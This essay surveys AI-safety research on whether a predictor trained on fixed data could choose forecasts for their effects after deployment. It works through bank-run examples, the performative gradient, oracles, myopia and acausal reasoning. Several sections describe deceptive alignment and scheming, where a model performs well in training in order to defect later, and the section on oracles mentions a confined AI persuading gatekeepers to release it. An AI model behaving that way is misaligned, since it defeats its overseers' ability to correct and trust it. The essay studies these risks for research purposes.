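# Can a model trained only to predict act on goals that appear after deployment?

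## Predictors, training and deployment

A predictor is a machine learning model that developers train only to make its predictions match data. Its training does not reward it for the effects of its predictions. Examples include a lender's model that estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and a language model in the first stage of its training, when it learns to continue stored text. Developers call the result of that stage a base model, and usually train it further to act as an assistant.

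People act on predictions, so a published forecast can move a market or start a run on a bank. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a capable predictor could come to choose its outputs to bring about such effects after deployment, when people put it to use. Some argue that a model can fit its data well and still have aims that show only in new circumstances. Others reply that such behaviour needs a cause, and that events after deployment cannot shape a model whose training has already ended. The answer matters for the design proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want to build AI systems around a predictor because they expect it to have no stake in which outcomes follow from its answers.

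The dispute grew out of work on question-answering machines. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains the appeal of oracles by noting that libertarians and communists would disagree about what a safe autonomous AI should value, but would agree that a safe oracle stays confined and answers accurately. However, an oracle might persuade people to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had played a confined AI in five role-plays and talked the human gatekeeper into releasing him in three. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, therefore assumed perfect confinement and studied the answers themselves, which still affect whoever reads them. They also assumed that the oracle sought reward,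 and one of their remedies was a "counterfactual oracle", which earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, asked whether a simple sequence predictor could replace the reward-seeking machine. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that it could. Nobody had put a goal into the sequence predictor, so anyone who still worried about its goals had to explain where they would come from.

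### How training works, and when it stops

A predictor is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them. Suppose the data are bank records, each with a balance sheet and a note of whether the bank later failed. The model takes in a balance sheet and outputs a probability of failure, p. A loss function then scores the forecast against what happened, with lower scores being better. Under log loss, a common choice, the score is −ln p if the bank failed and −ln(1 − p) if it survived. A forecast of 5% scores about 0.05 if the bank survives and 3.00 if it fails. Language models work the same way with more possible outcomes. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that came next.

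Gradient descent improves the weights. For each batch of records, software calculates whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose 5 in every 100 banks failed and nothing in the balance sheets distinguishes them from the survivors. If the model forecasts failure with probability p, each failure pushes the forecast up by 1 − p and each survival pushes it down by p, on the log-odds scale that such models usually work with. At a forecast of 5%, the 5 failures push up by 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 and the 95 survivals push down by 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, so the pushes cancel and the forecast settles at 5%.

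Log loss encourages accurate probabilities because it corresponds to a strictly proper scoring rule. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a rule under which, if outcomes follow a distribution q, reporting q earns a better average score than reporting anything else. The definition assumes that q stays the same whatever is reported, so the guarantee no longer holds once a report can change q.

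The training signal is everything that changes the model's weights, such as gradient updates, or determines which version of the model developers keep. Developers often save many versions during training and keep the one that does best on records they had set aside, and this choice also shapes the final model.

When training ends, developers usually freeze the model, so its weights don't change during use and are the same for every user. A frozen model still responds to new inputs. In a long conversation, its earlier sentences are part of the input, so one output can influence the next. What happens during use depends on the deployment protocol, meaning the rules about who sees the outputs, what the operators withhold, and what they log or feed back.

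When training continues during use, a model's outputs can affect its later training data. Byrnes (2019), in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, describes an "interactive environment" as one where a system's inputs depend on its previous outputs or internal states. Ordinary language-model training does not fit that description, since developers download the documents beforehand and present them in an order that the model's guesses cannot affect. Byrnes contrasts this with a model that fills in the name of a promising solar-cell material, after which engineers immediately train it on papers about that material. Bengio and colleagues rule out such feedback for their predictor. Consequences observed after deployment may enter a larger dataset for a later training run, but they never reach the current run, and the choice among saved versions depends only on the fixed data.

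Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, argued in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a model in continuous training still has to respond to each new case before anyone can correct it. In that respect, continuous training is closer than it looks to training a model and then deploying it, because each new case is a small deployment. Further training may correct the model afterwards, but that is little help if its first mistake can't be undone.

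### What counts as pursuing a goal

Behaviour is goal-directed when a system's outputs reliably bring about some outcome across varied circumstances, and change when reaching that outcome requires it. The second condition is needed because something can produce an outcome reliably without aiming at it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle. If someone drills a hole in the side of the bottle, the cap does nothing different, whereas a person trying to keep the water in would cover the hole.

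Bengio and colleagues give a statistical version of the same idea, in which behaviour is aimed at an outcome if it reliably produces that outcome when unaimed behaviour almost never would. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) sets out common challenges to behavioural definitions and then discusses mechanistic ones, which identify goals from a system's internal workings. The behavioural definition suits predictors because it concerns outputs, which are how a predictor affects the world. But behaviour during training may provide little evidence about a model's goals, because two models can give identical answers on every training example and differ on the first unfamiliar one.

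Hubinger and colleagues chose a mechanistic definition for that reason. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches through settings of the weights. If the network it produces also runs a search of its own, that network is an inner optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser", and the objective it searches with is its inner objective. The inner objective may differ from the loss, because gradient descent selects only for performance on the training data. After training, the loss is no longer used in computing an answer. An inner optimiser also need not behave in a goal-directed way. It might search through several readings of a sentence merely to guess the next word, without steering anything outside itself. A model can also show goal-directed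 behaviour without any search, for example if it steers its readers through habits of persuasion picked up from text.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In a simpler version with invented figures, the past records cover a time when nobody published forecasts, and 5% of banks of a certain kind failed. The newspaper then starts printing the model's forecasts. If the forecast for a bank is below 50%, depositors ignore it and the failure rate stays at 5%. If it is 50% or above, they withdraw their money and 99% of the banks fail.

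A self-confirming prediction, also called a fixed point, is one that comes true once it is published. This world has two. Print 5% and 5% of the banks fail; print 99% and 99% fail. To compare them, let r be the failure rate that follows from publishing the forecast p. The expected log loss is

−[r ln p + (1 − r) ln(1 − p)].

For a forecast of 5%, the loss is 0.05 × 2.996 + 0.95 × 0.051, or about 0.199. For a forecast of 99%, it is 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.056. The last column of the table gives the loss for the same forecasts on the old records, where the failure rate is 5% regardless of the forecast.

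| Forecast | Failure rate once published | Expected loss once published | Expected loss on old records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| 49% | 5% | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 75% | 99% | 0.299 | 1.331 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.056 | 4.375 |

A predictor that chose forecasts for their effects on its score would print 99% and cause the bank run. It would do this because near-certain outcomes are easy to predict and so score well, not because the score rewards bank failures. If a 1% forecast could calm depositors enough to lower the failure rate to 1%, it would earn the same 0.056. Both forecasts would be accurate. Someone who later checked the newspaper's record would find no calibration error, because banks with a 99% forecast would have failed 99% of the time.

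Choosing predictions only for accuracy can even lead to an outcome far from anything that would have happened without a forecast. Armstrong's *Self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad* (2019) describes a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but then asks the recipient to predict the gift. The donor will give one pound less than the prediction, or nothing if the prediction is zero, so zero is the only accurate prediction.

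A consequence-blind predictor ignores the effects of its own forecast and outputs 5% because that is the rate in the records. A consequence-aware predictor takes those effects into account, but this alone does not lead it to forecast the bank run. It could calculate that both forecasts would come true and still need a rule for choosing between them. The harm comes from a rule that picks the forecast with the lower expected loss. Such a rule can also make forecasts less accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues let the chance of a run vary smoothly with the forecast, which gives fixed points, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, at 10%, 60% and 90%. On their curve, the forecast with the lowest expected log loss is about 97%, but the chance of a run is then only about 94%. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability that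 results from it.

One bank run would not show that the predictor's behaviour was goal-directed, because a fault could also make it print 99%. A better test is to change how depositors respond to the forecast. Suppose they now flee only if it is 99.5% or above. A faulty model still prints 99%, so the depositors stay calm and its expected loss rises to 4.375. A model that picks forecasts for their effects moves to 99.5%, which sets off the run again and gives an expected loss of about 0.058.

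Whether training on events after publication would produce such a model depends on the training signal. Gradient descent treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. If a model starts by forecasting 5%, the failure rate is 5% and the forecast stays there, while if it starts at 60%, the failure rate is 99% and the forecast rises. Neither model compares the two fixed points. A 2019 post, *Predictors as Agents*, first argued that a predictor would output whichever fixed point gave it the best score. Its author later withdrew the argument, reasoning that a model in training matches the mix of outcomes it currently encounters and does not shift towards the easier ones. A commenter on the post noted that the effect returns if developers try many random settings of the weights, publish forecasts from every version and keep the best performer, because the version that forecasts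 99% scores best.

In the harder case, developers train the model on the old records alone and then freeze it. Training on those records strongly discourages predicting the bank run, since a forecast of 99% incurs 22 times the loss of a forecast of 5%. Given a balance sheet just like the old ones, the frozen model will print about 5%, whoever is reading. To print 99%, it would need something in its input that differs from the records and indicates publication, such as the newspaper's name or a user's description of the readers. It would also need weights that turn this information into a forecast chosen for its effect. The old records contain no published forecasts, so training on them neither rewards nor penalises what a model would do with one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) starts from the same problem, that if all anyone knows about a model is that it learned a prediction task,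 its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be anything.

If a model that learned only from the old records could come to cause the bank run, there must be a causal path to its weights or its present input. Someone who expects the run should be able to say what that path is.

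## The view that such behaviour needs a causal path

People who doubt that a frozen predictor would cause the bank run point out that training set its weights before anyone published a forecast. Everything the model does after deployment comes from those weights and its present input.

1. The starting weights, the stored data, the loss with the rest of the training procedure, and chance (such as the random order of the batches) together fix the final weights.
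2. What happens after deployment is none of these things.
3. So training did not give any weight its value because of what that value would bring about after deployment.
4. Sustained pursuit of a goal, across varied circumstances, is very unlikely unless something selected for it.
5. So the deployed model is very unlikely to steer the world towards a goal.

The argument's weak conclusion, step 3, is that nothing in training rewarded steering the world. Its strong conclusion, step 5, is that the model will not steer the world. Someone can consistently accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one, because models do many things that nobody rewarded. For example, a model that has seen only balance sheets in dollars will still print some number for a balance sheet in yen. The strong conclusion follows from the weak one only with step 4, the premise about selection. According to this premise,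 unrewarded behaviour is common, but pursuing a goal is not the sort of behaviour that arises by accident.

The bank example shows why people find that premise plausible. To cause the run on purpose, and to keep causing it when depositors start to flee at a different forecast, a model has to take into account that readers will see its forecast, predict how they will respond, compare the resulting scores and print the forecast that scores best. An error in any step would most likely produce a poor forecast and no run. If nothing in training favoured this combination of steps, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the weights to contain it.

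### What counts as a causal path

On this view, a frozen model can still react to its deployment, since its input may show that people will read the forecast. Information about the effects of forecasts can also reach the weights through the training data. Suppose the old records include 1,000 banks about which a rival newspaper had published a forecast of 50% or more, and 99% of those banks failed. A predictor trained on these records will learn that a bank with a published forecast of 80% will almost certainly fail, since learning this lowers its loss. Its weights then contain the information needed to cause a run. But the rival's forecast is part of the model's input, and the model's own output has no effect on the records. Training therefore rewards the model for treating a published forecast as evidence, but never for choosing a forecast for its effect.

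Training and deployment can also share causes. The same kind of depositor may appear in the old records and among the newspaper's readers, so the records can be a good guide to deployment even though deployment didn't influence them. Developers who expect to sell the model to newspapers may choose its data with that in mind. Their expectations about deployment then affect the weights, but the actual outcomes still don't.

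Many causal paths run between deployment and the model, but the argument depends on the absence of one in particular. That path would run from the effects of the model's outputs back to its weights, so that weights which produced useful effects became more likely to be kept. The other paths can explain how a model might have learned how to start a bank run, but not why it would start one.

### The two terms of the gradient

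The weak conclusion has an exact mathematical form. Write θ for the weights, z for a data point (a bank and what became of it) and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on that data point. If people react to the forecasts, the probability of z also depends on the weights, so call it P(z; θ). The expected loss once the model is in use is

L(θ) = Σ P(z; θ) ℓ(z; θ),

where the sum runs over all possible data points. A change in the weights alters both factors. Write ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. The product rule gives two sums, and because ∇P = P ∇ ln P, each of them is an average over the data:

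∇L(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇ ln P(z; θ)].

Izzo, Ying and Zou derive this formula in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) for cases where deploying a model changes the data. The first term, the mean gradient of the loss, measures how a change in the weights would affect the fit if the data stayed the same. The second term is the mean of the loss times the gradient of the log-probability of the data. It holds the loss on each data point fixed and measures how a change in the weights would make high-loss points rarer or more common, so following it makes the world easier to predict.

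When the data are stored records, their probability does not depend on the weights, so the gradient of their log-probability is zero and the second term vanishes. The gradient of the loss after deployment may have a large second term, but training on stored records never calculates it.

Ordinary training leaves the term out even when developers train on live outcomes that the forecasts have affected, because gradient descent treats each outcome as given. In their survey of this field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that the first term on its own can lead only to a stable point. A model is at a stable point if no other model would better fit the data that its deployment produces. A model is at an optimal point if it has the lowest loss when every model is scored on the data that its own deployment would produce.

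The smooth bank-run curve from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how far apart the two can be. If the newspaper prints the probability p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Treat the forecast itself as the only adjustable number. Under log loss, the slope of the expected loss is then

(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln((1 − p)/p),

where f′(p) is the slope of the curve, or how strongly depositors respond to a small change in the forecast. The table gives both terms at four forecasts. Gradient descent lowers the forecast where the slope is positive and raises it where the slope is negative.

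| Forecast | Chance of a run | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | +0.88 | +0.88 |
| 55% | 53.8% | +0.05 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | +1.34 | −1.34 | 0 |

Suppose the newspaper trains on live outcomes and starts from a forecast of 55%. The first term alone pushes the forecast down, because runs happen slightly less often than predicted, until it settles at 10%. With both terms, the forecast rises instead to about 97%, where the expected loss is lowest. Adding the second term would therefore lead the newspaper to cause bank runs.

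On the old records f′(p) is zero, so only the first term is left. In the simpler version of the example, even live training with both terms would leave a forecast of 5% unchanged. Small changes around 5% don't affect depositors, so the gradient doesn't reflect the better score at 99%. Without the second term, live training can still end in a bank run, but only if the forecast starts high enough.

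Estimating the second term takes deliberate effort. The algorithm that Izzo and colleagues propose deploys a series of slightly different models, records how the data change from one to the next and estimates the term from the differences. Its general form needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates the two terms separately, and it uses finite differences to estimate the effect of the weights on the data, comparing what happens at slightly different settings. This supports the causal-path view, because a quantity this hard to estimate is unlikely to enter ordinary training unnoticed. However, Treutlein and Hudson, two of the researchers behind the bank-run curve, point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point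 predictions* that some reinforcement learning methods restore the second term, as can a search over training settings that keeps the ones that perform best after deployment.

The two research communities disagree about whether omitting the second term is a flaw. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) attributes the poor results of some earlier methods to this omission, and Kehrenberg and colleagues assume that whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimal point. That is reasonable for a navigation service that wants its route forecasts to work out well. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer predictors without the second term, because such predictors give their forecasts without selecting among self-confirming predictions to improve their score.

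### Fitting a record that already exists

Two safety researchers had made the same case in words in 2019. One was John Maxwell, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to a story by the researcher Abram Demski about a prediction machine. Maxwell expects such a machine to be a "dualist", meaning that it would treat data about itself like any other data. Its model of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, but nothing in the model would identify that machine as the one making the prediction. He contrasts this with a stock analyst who is about to write a column calling a company overvalued, realises that it would make investors sell, and looks for a column that would still be true after publication. Maxwell argues that this check is an extra ability that prediction does not require, and that a predictor would not have it by default.

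He adds that a predictor cannot use its answer as evidence while it is still working the answer out. Demski replied in the comments that the predictor might still have good guesses about its answer. The point is also weaker for language models, which read the earlier part of their own answer as they write the rest. Hubinger disputed the dualism itself, arguing that training favours simple models and that a simple model would use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself.

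Maxwell's claim about training does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. He wrote that gradient descent searches for parameters that minimise a loss on a given dataset ("Selection, not control") and takes no account of later rounds of training on data that do not exist yet. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, at first thought that training would favour a model able to find self-confirming predictions, since those come true, but he was thinking of a model that learns from outcomes it has affected. He agreed that such behaviour was unlikely in a model trained on data it cannot affect and then frozen.

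They continued to disagree about live training, and the two-term gradient explains much of the disagreement. Finnveden's clearest example was a procedure that makes random changes until something works. Such a procedure responds to the effects of predictions, and he acknowledged that gradient descent is different in this respect. Maxwell thought it conceivable that a model trained on a record of its own past predictions and their results would learn to make more self-fulfilling ones. That causal path would run through the data and need no live feedback.

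Paul Christiano made his case in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. He said that developers normally gather data, perhaps while using earlier models, and then search for the parameters that would have predicted those data best, not for parameters that would predict well when used in the world. The data may come from a world full of machine learning systems, one of which may even be the same oracle with different parameters. But every candidate set of parameters is scored on the same data, which have already been collected, so none can improve its score by changing them.

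Christiano accepted that repeating this procedure leads to self-confirming predictions, and asked why that would be bad. He wanted to get useful work from machine learning without creating powerful optimisation that works against people, and he thought fitting a finished record did not create any. Wei Dai, another participant, objected that developers also use regularisers, which are penalties that discourage overfitting, so training does not select a model on fit to the data alone. Christiano answered that using a regulariser is much like searching a smaller set of models. The numbered argument can accommodate the objection, since a regulariser is part of the training procedure and does not depend on anything that happens after deployment.

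He also considered a predictor whose internal steps are partly random. Training would make a step more likely if the loss in that round was lower than expected, and less likely if it was higher. Like the second term, this rule multiplies a loss by the gradient of a log-probability, but the probability is of the model's own internal steps, not of events in the world. On stored data, the rule would reinforce whichever internal steps improved the fit, but it still wouldn't reward the model for changing an outcome.

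### From "nothing rewarded it" to "it will not happen"

Christiano did not think the strong conclusion followed from facts about reward. In the contest thread, he gave an example of reasoning he wanted to avoid, which was that a model will not manipulate because manipulation does not help it get a high reward. That inference assumes that the model is trying to get a high reward. Christiano wanted people to argue from selection instead, by showing that some available model has a certain property and that training will find a model with it. If many models fit the records equally well, we cannot tell which of them training will find just from knowing that manipulation is not rewarded.

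In the same thread, Hubinger proposed a scheme in which an oracle answers a tree of related questions. He worried that the oracle might give answers that made one another easier to predict. To remove the benefit of doing so, he subtracted the average loss on the other answers from the loss on each answer, so that a gain for one would be a loss for the rest. He then noticed that the subtracted amount does not depend on the answer being scored, so its gradient is zero and it has no effect on training. He concluded that gradient descent does not distinguish a model whose objective covers one question from a model whose objective covers many. The same reasoning applies to the bank run. If effects on depositors contribute nothing to the gradient, training does not teach the model to seek them, but it also does not remove that aim if the model acquires it in another way.

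The argument therefore depends on what "selected for it" means in the premise that sustained pursuit of a goal is very unlikely unless something selected for it. On a narrow reading, training must have rewarded the effects of pursuing the goal after deployment. The weak conclusion rules that out, so the strong conclusion follows, but the premise is doubtful because training can produce an ability as a by-product of rewarding something else. On a broad reading, training need only have rewarded something that also produces goal pursuit. This premise is much easier to believe, but the weak conclusion is no longer enough to establish the strong one. A defender of the argument must also show that training for accuracy on the stored data does not produce goal pursuit. Text written by people with plans of their own is an obvious place to look for a counterexample.

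Treutlein and Hudson write that a predictor trained on historical data "may never learn" to optimise outcomes through its predictions, since doing so gives no advantage on data it cannot influence. In discussing live training, they also warn that a model with the right incentives on every training example might still optimise something different on new cases.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who commented on Maxwell's post, described how that could happen. Suppose a predictor considers many hypotheses about the world and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. Some of the hypotheses might themselves be intelligent agents with goals. Such an agent could predict correctly to gain influence over the output, then make a different prediction when doing so would have irreversible effects in its favour. The weak conclusion would be true of that predictor, since the agent had been rewarded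 only for accuracy on past data and not for effects on the world, but the strong conclusion would be false.

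## The view that fitting the data leaves the goal open

Kosoy's example is part of a broader argument against the strong conclusion. Its proponents accept that nothing after deployment can shape a frozen model's weights. But many different models fit the same records equally well, and some of them would behave differently once people read their forecasts. On this view, the cause of that behavior lies entirely in training, which builds general machinery for producing good forecasts from varied records. That machinery may include an objective for choosing among possible answers, which first makes a visible difference when the model receives new inputs after deployment.

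Training would have selected for this objective only in the broad sense that it rewarded the accurate forecasts the machinery produced. Bengio and colleagues argue the opposite, that dangerous predictors are rare and that nothing in training favors them.

### Two predictors that agree on every record

Suppose two models have learned from the old bank records, including the 1,000 banks with a rival newspaper's forecast. One is consequence-blind and prints its estimate of the failure rate. The other is consequence-aware. For each possible forecast, it estimates the failure rate that would follow if it gave that forecast and calculates the expected log loss. It then prints the forecast with the lowest expected loss.

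For an ordinary old record, the consequence-aware model estimates a failure rate of 5% whichever answer it evaluates, because nobody was reading the answer. The expected loss is 0.1997 for a forecast of 4%, 0.1985 for 5% and 0.1995 for 6%, so it prints 5%, as the other model does. The two models give different answers only when the input indicates that the newspaper will publish the answer.

| Input | Failure rate | Consequence-blind forecast | Consequence-aware forecast |
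|---|---|---|---|
| Old record, no published forecast | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Old record, rival's forecast of 50% or more | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| New bank, model's own forecast to be published | 5% if the forecast is below 50%, otherwise 99% | 5% | 99% |

Developers who compared the models on set-aside old records would find no difference. Gradient descent would not separate them either. Every weight in either model affects the loss only through the forecast, and at a forecast of 5%, the pushes from failures and survivals cancel. The average push on each weight is therefore zero, including the weights that make the second model search for the best-scoring answer. Meanwhile, that model has learned from the rival's forecasts how depositors react.

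Two models can fit the training data equally well without being equally likely to result from training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, gives a reason to expect a model that simply reports its estimates. Any good predictor has to estimate probabilities. One that maximises its expected score must also calculate what to report, and under a proper scoring rule that extra calculation never changes the answer during training. The strength of this argument depends on how strongly training favours the shorter calculation. The two models behave differently in the paper's example, where publishing a forecast of either 80% or 30% would make that forecast accurate. A score-maximiser reports 80%, because its expected log loss is 0.50, compared with 0.61 for 30%. A model that simply reports its estimates has no preference between the two and needs some other way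 to choose.

### How an inner objective can differ from the loss

Hubinger and colleagues describe the same problem for inner optimisers in general. In one of their examples, developers reward a maze-running model for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red, so a model that seeks doors earns the same reward as one that seeks red things. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the model may still navigate skilfully but head for a red object instead of a door.

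More informative data would not always help. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward gives the data enough information to identify the lamp, rather than the button, as the right objective. But a model that maximises button presses and one that maximises light will both press the button as often as they can. Training selects on outputs, so it can't favour one model over the other.

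Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. An inner optimiser with a different objective might perform well in training because it expects that poor performance would lead training to change it. In their toy example, a model moves around a grid five times, and training can change its weights only after the first two runs. The developers want it to reach corner A, while its inner objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If it goes to B at once, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. They give three conditions for such behaviour:

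1. The model has an objective that extends across updates to its weights.
2. It can represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

The consequence-aware bank model needs none of these. It prints 5% on the old records because that answer scores best there, not to avoid modification. So the claim that data leave the goal open doesn't depend on deception. Deception would make the problem harder to correct, because a model could also give the right answers on new training examples that the developers chose in order to expose its objective.

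For a predictor, the first condition is a serious obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues thought that objectives spanning several updates would most plausibly arise where the training task required them, for example where actions had permanent consequences or the model had to plan across episodes. Training on stored records involves neither. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out that Hubinger and colleagues' examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and say the examples cannot establish much about a model that only learns to imitate human behaviour. They also doubt the second condition. A model trained on a fixed record never observes its outputs affecting the world, so an agent inside it could do its job without representing anything beyond the present computation.

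### Three ways to generalise from historical data

Hudson and Treutlein examine what an oracle trained on historical data might do once its answers have effects. They would like it to ignore everything its answer causes or implies, but they think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and say nobody knows how to make it more likely.

One distinction is between factual and counterfactual oracles. A factual oracle predicts what will actually happen, including the effects of its answer. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer had no influence, perhaps because nobody sees it. Hudson and Treutlein don't say which is the default, because historical data contain no case in which the two would differ.

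A counterfactual question also doesn't guarantee safety. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman knows the fight is fictional, but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could choose its description of an imaginary world for the effects that description would have on the real one. Conversely, a factual oracle could be consequence-blind if it were a "dualist" in Maxwell's sense. Using several counterfactual oracles can also weaken the protection each would provide alone. If two companies ask their oracles about semiconductor prices, each forecast ignores its own influence but accounts for people reading the other. The two oracles can then produce a self-confirming prediction that neither would have made alone.

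Oracles also differ in whether they are myopic, meaning that they consider only the accuracy of the present prediction. A non-myopic oracle that maximises its total accuracy over all future questions would prefer a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error would prefer to receive no more questions. During training, both would give the same answers as a myopic oracle. Hudson and Treutlein think it at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopia by default, but they are uncertain and know of no way to make myopia more likely.

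Myopia alone would not prevent the bank run, because predicting 99% improves the score on that same forecast. Hudson and Treutlein expect an oracle that is myopic but aware of its predictions' consequences to give the first self-confirming prediction it finds or, if it knows of several, the one with the highest expected accuracy.

The last distinction is how an oracle assesses its influence. A causal oracle considers only the effects of its answer, while an acausal oracle also considers what its answer reveals about the answers of similar models, such as its copies. Suppose many copies each forecast a different bank, and each cares only about its own forecast. An acausal copy might make its forecast slightly less accurate to make another copy's bank easier to predict, because its choice is evidence that the other copies are doing the same for it. Acausal reasoning can therefore undo the benefit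 of myopia.

Hudson and Treutlein hope that causal reasoning is the default, because the oracle's predictions don't affect the outcomes in the training data. But they add that a clever acausal oracle would give the same answers on those data as a causal one. Their optimism about both myopia and causal reasoning therefore depends on which model training tends to produce when several fit the data equally well.

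### Goals without time limits

In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that models will be myopic. Training rewards a model only for what happens within an episode, which for a simple predictor is a single forecast. But goals have no time limits by default, and Carlsmith argues that making a model indifferent to everything after a certain point takes extra work. If developers give a model five minutes for a maths problem, it may learn the goal of solving the problem, which doesn't expire after five minutes. A model may also measure time in processing steps or words rather than minutes, so any limit it does learn may not match the end of the episode.

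Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that training will produce goals that reach beyond the episode. Training does not directly encourage such goals, and it penalises them when they reduce reward within the episode. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a problem would score badly if it spent them writing an appeal for the world to solve it within the next century. Developers can also look for these goals. If they suspect that a model wants gold coins over all time, they can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it to take the coins now. This test is less reliable once the model knows that it is in training, because it might take the coins now to protect its long-term goal.

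Wei Dai made a more general version of this objection in a 2019 discussion of counterfactual oracles. He argued that some of a model's weights probably control how far ahead it looks, and that if looking ahead raises the loss on the current question, gradient descent will adjust those weights until the model is fully myopic. Hubinger replied that a farsighted model might be easier to find. Reinforcement learning often discounts rewards step by step within an episode, but it has no separate discount between episodes. In the real world, where the boundary between episodes is unclear, a model might naturally keep applying the same discounting past the end of an episode. Dai answered that he had in mind a predictor trained on labelled examples, which need not have steps or discounting within an episode. Looking ahead would then require something extra, and gradient descent would remove it.

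Dai's answer works well for a model whose farsightedness affects its answers in training. A predictor that mistakenly tried to make later records easier to predict would lose accuracy on the current record and gain nothing, since the later records already exist. But a farsighted model might correctly represent that it cannot influence those records. It would give the same answers as a myopic model, so gradient descent would not remove its farsightedness, though a regulariser might.

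Longer-term goals could lead a model to cooperate with training, but language-model pre-training seems unlikely to lengthen a model's goals for that reason. The loss for each word depends on the stored text, and the model then receives the actual next word rather than its own guess, so sacrificing accuracy on one word doesn't help with the next. Deceptive cooperation would serve the model's goals only if they extended past the end of training, which may be billions of words away. Extending them from one word to ten wouldn't make cooperation worthwhile, so gradient descent wouldn't favor that first small step. Knowing that it is in training also wouldn't lead a model without long-term goals to cooperate, so the benefits of cooperation wouldn't cause gradient descent to develop either property first.

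Carlsmith has a similar doubt. He thinks a tiny change to the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family would probably not make him devote himself to the distant future. But he does not rule out such a route, because intuitions about what small improvements can achieve across a huge number of weights are unreliable. Similar intuitions have led people to argue, wrongly, that eyes could not evolve.

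The pre-training argument is strongest against goals whose time horizons lengthen gradually, and weaker against Carlsmith's other route, in which a model acquires a goal that never had a time limit. A predictor could acquire such a goal only if training first produced something that pursues goals, and whether good prediction requires any planning is a separate dispute.

### Would training correct an imperfect schemer?

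A scheming model, one that cooperates in training to protect its own goal, is unlikely to scheme well at first. Suppose the consequence-aware bank model sometimes mistakes an old record for a forecast that people will read. If it prints 99% for one in every hundred ordinary records, its average loss rises from 0.199 to 0.240, and training will strongly penalize the mistake.

Hubinger and colleagues accept that when a model departs from good performance at the wrong time, training puts pressure on its objective. But updates might instead improve the model's planning until it no longer makes detectable mistakes. The bank model could lower its loss either by giving up its search for the best-scoring answer or by getting better at recognising old records. Gradient descent would make whichever small changes lowered the loss fastest, and there is no general reason to expect those changes to remove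 the objective. Once the model had stopped making such mistakes, its objective would have little influence on its training outputs, so training would put little pressure on the objective to change.

Cohen and Hutter argue that training would gradually remove even this flawless schemer. To do well, the model must contain a part that works out the correct answer. The scheming part's only useful role in training is then to pass that answer on, which is trivial. If training favors simplicity, it would replace the scheming part with something that always passes the answer on. Even without a preference for simplicity, training would repurpose the scheming part's weights to spot exceptions that the rest of the model had missed, where they would be more useful. The schemer couldn't prevent these changes, because choosing whether to pass on an answer gives it too little control over the updates to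 so many weights. Cohen and Hutter do not consider this argument conclusive.

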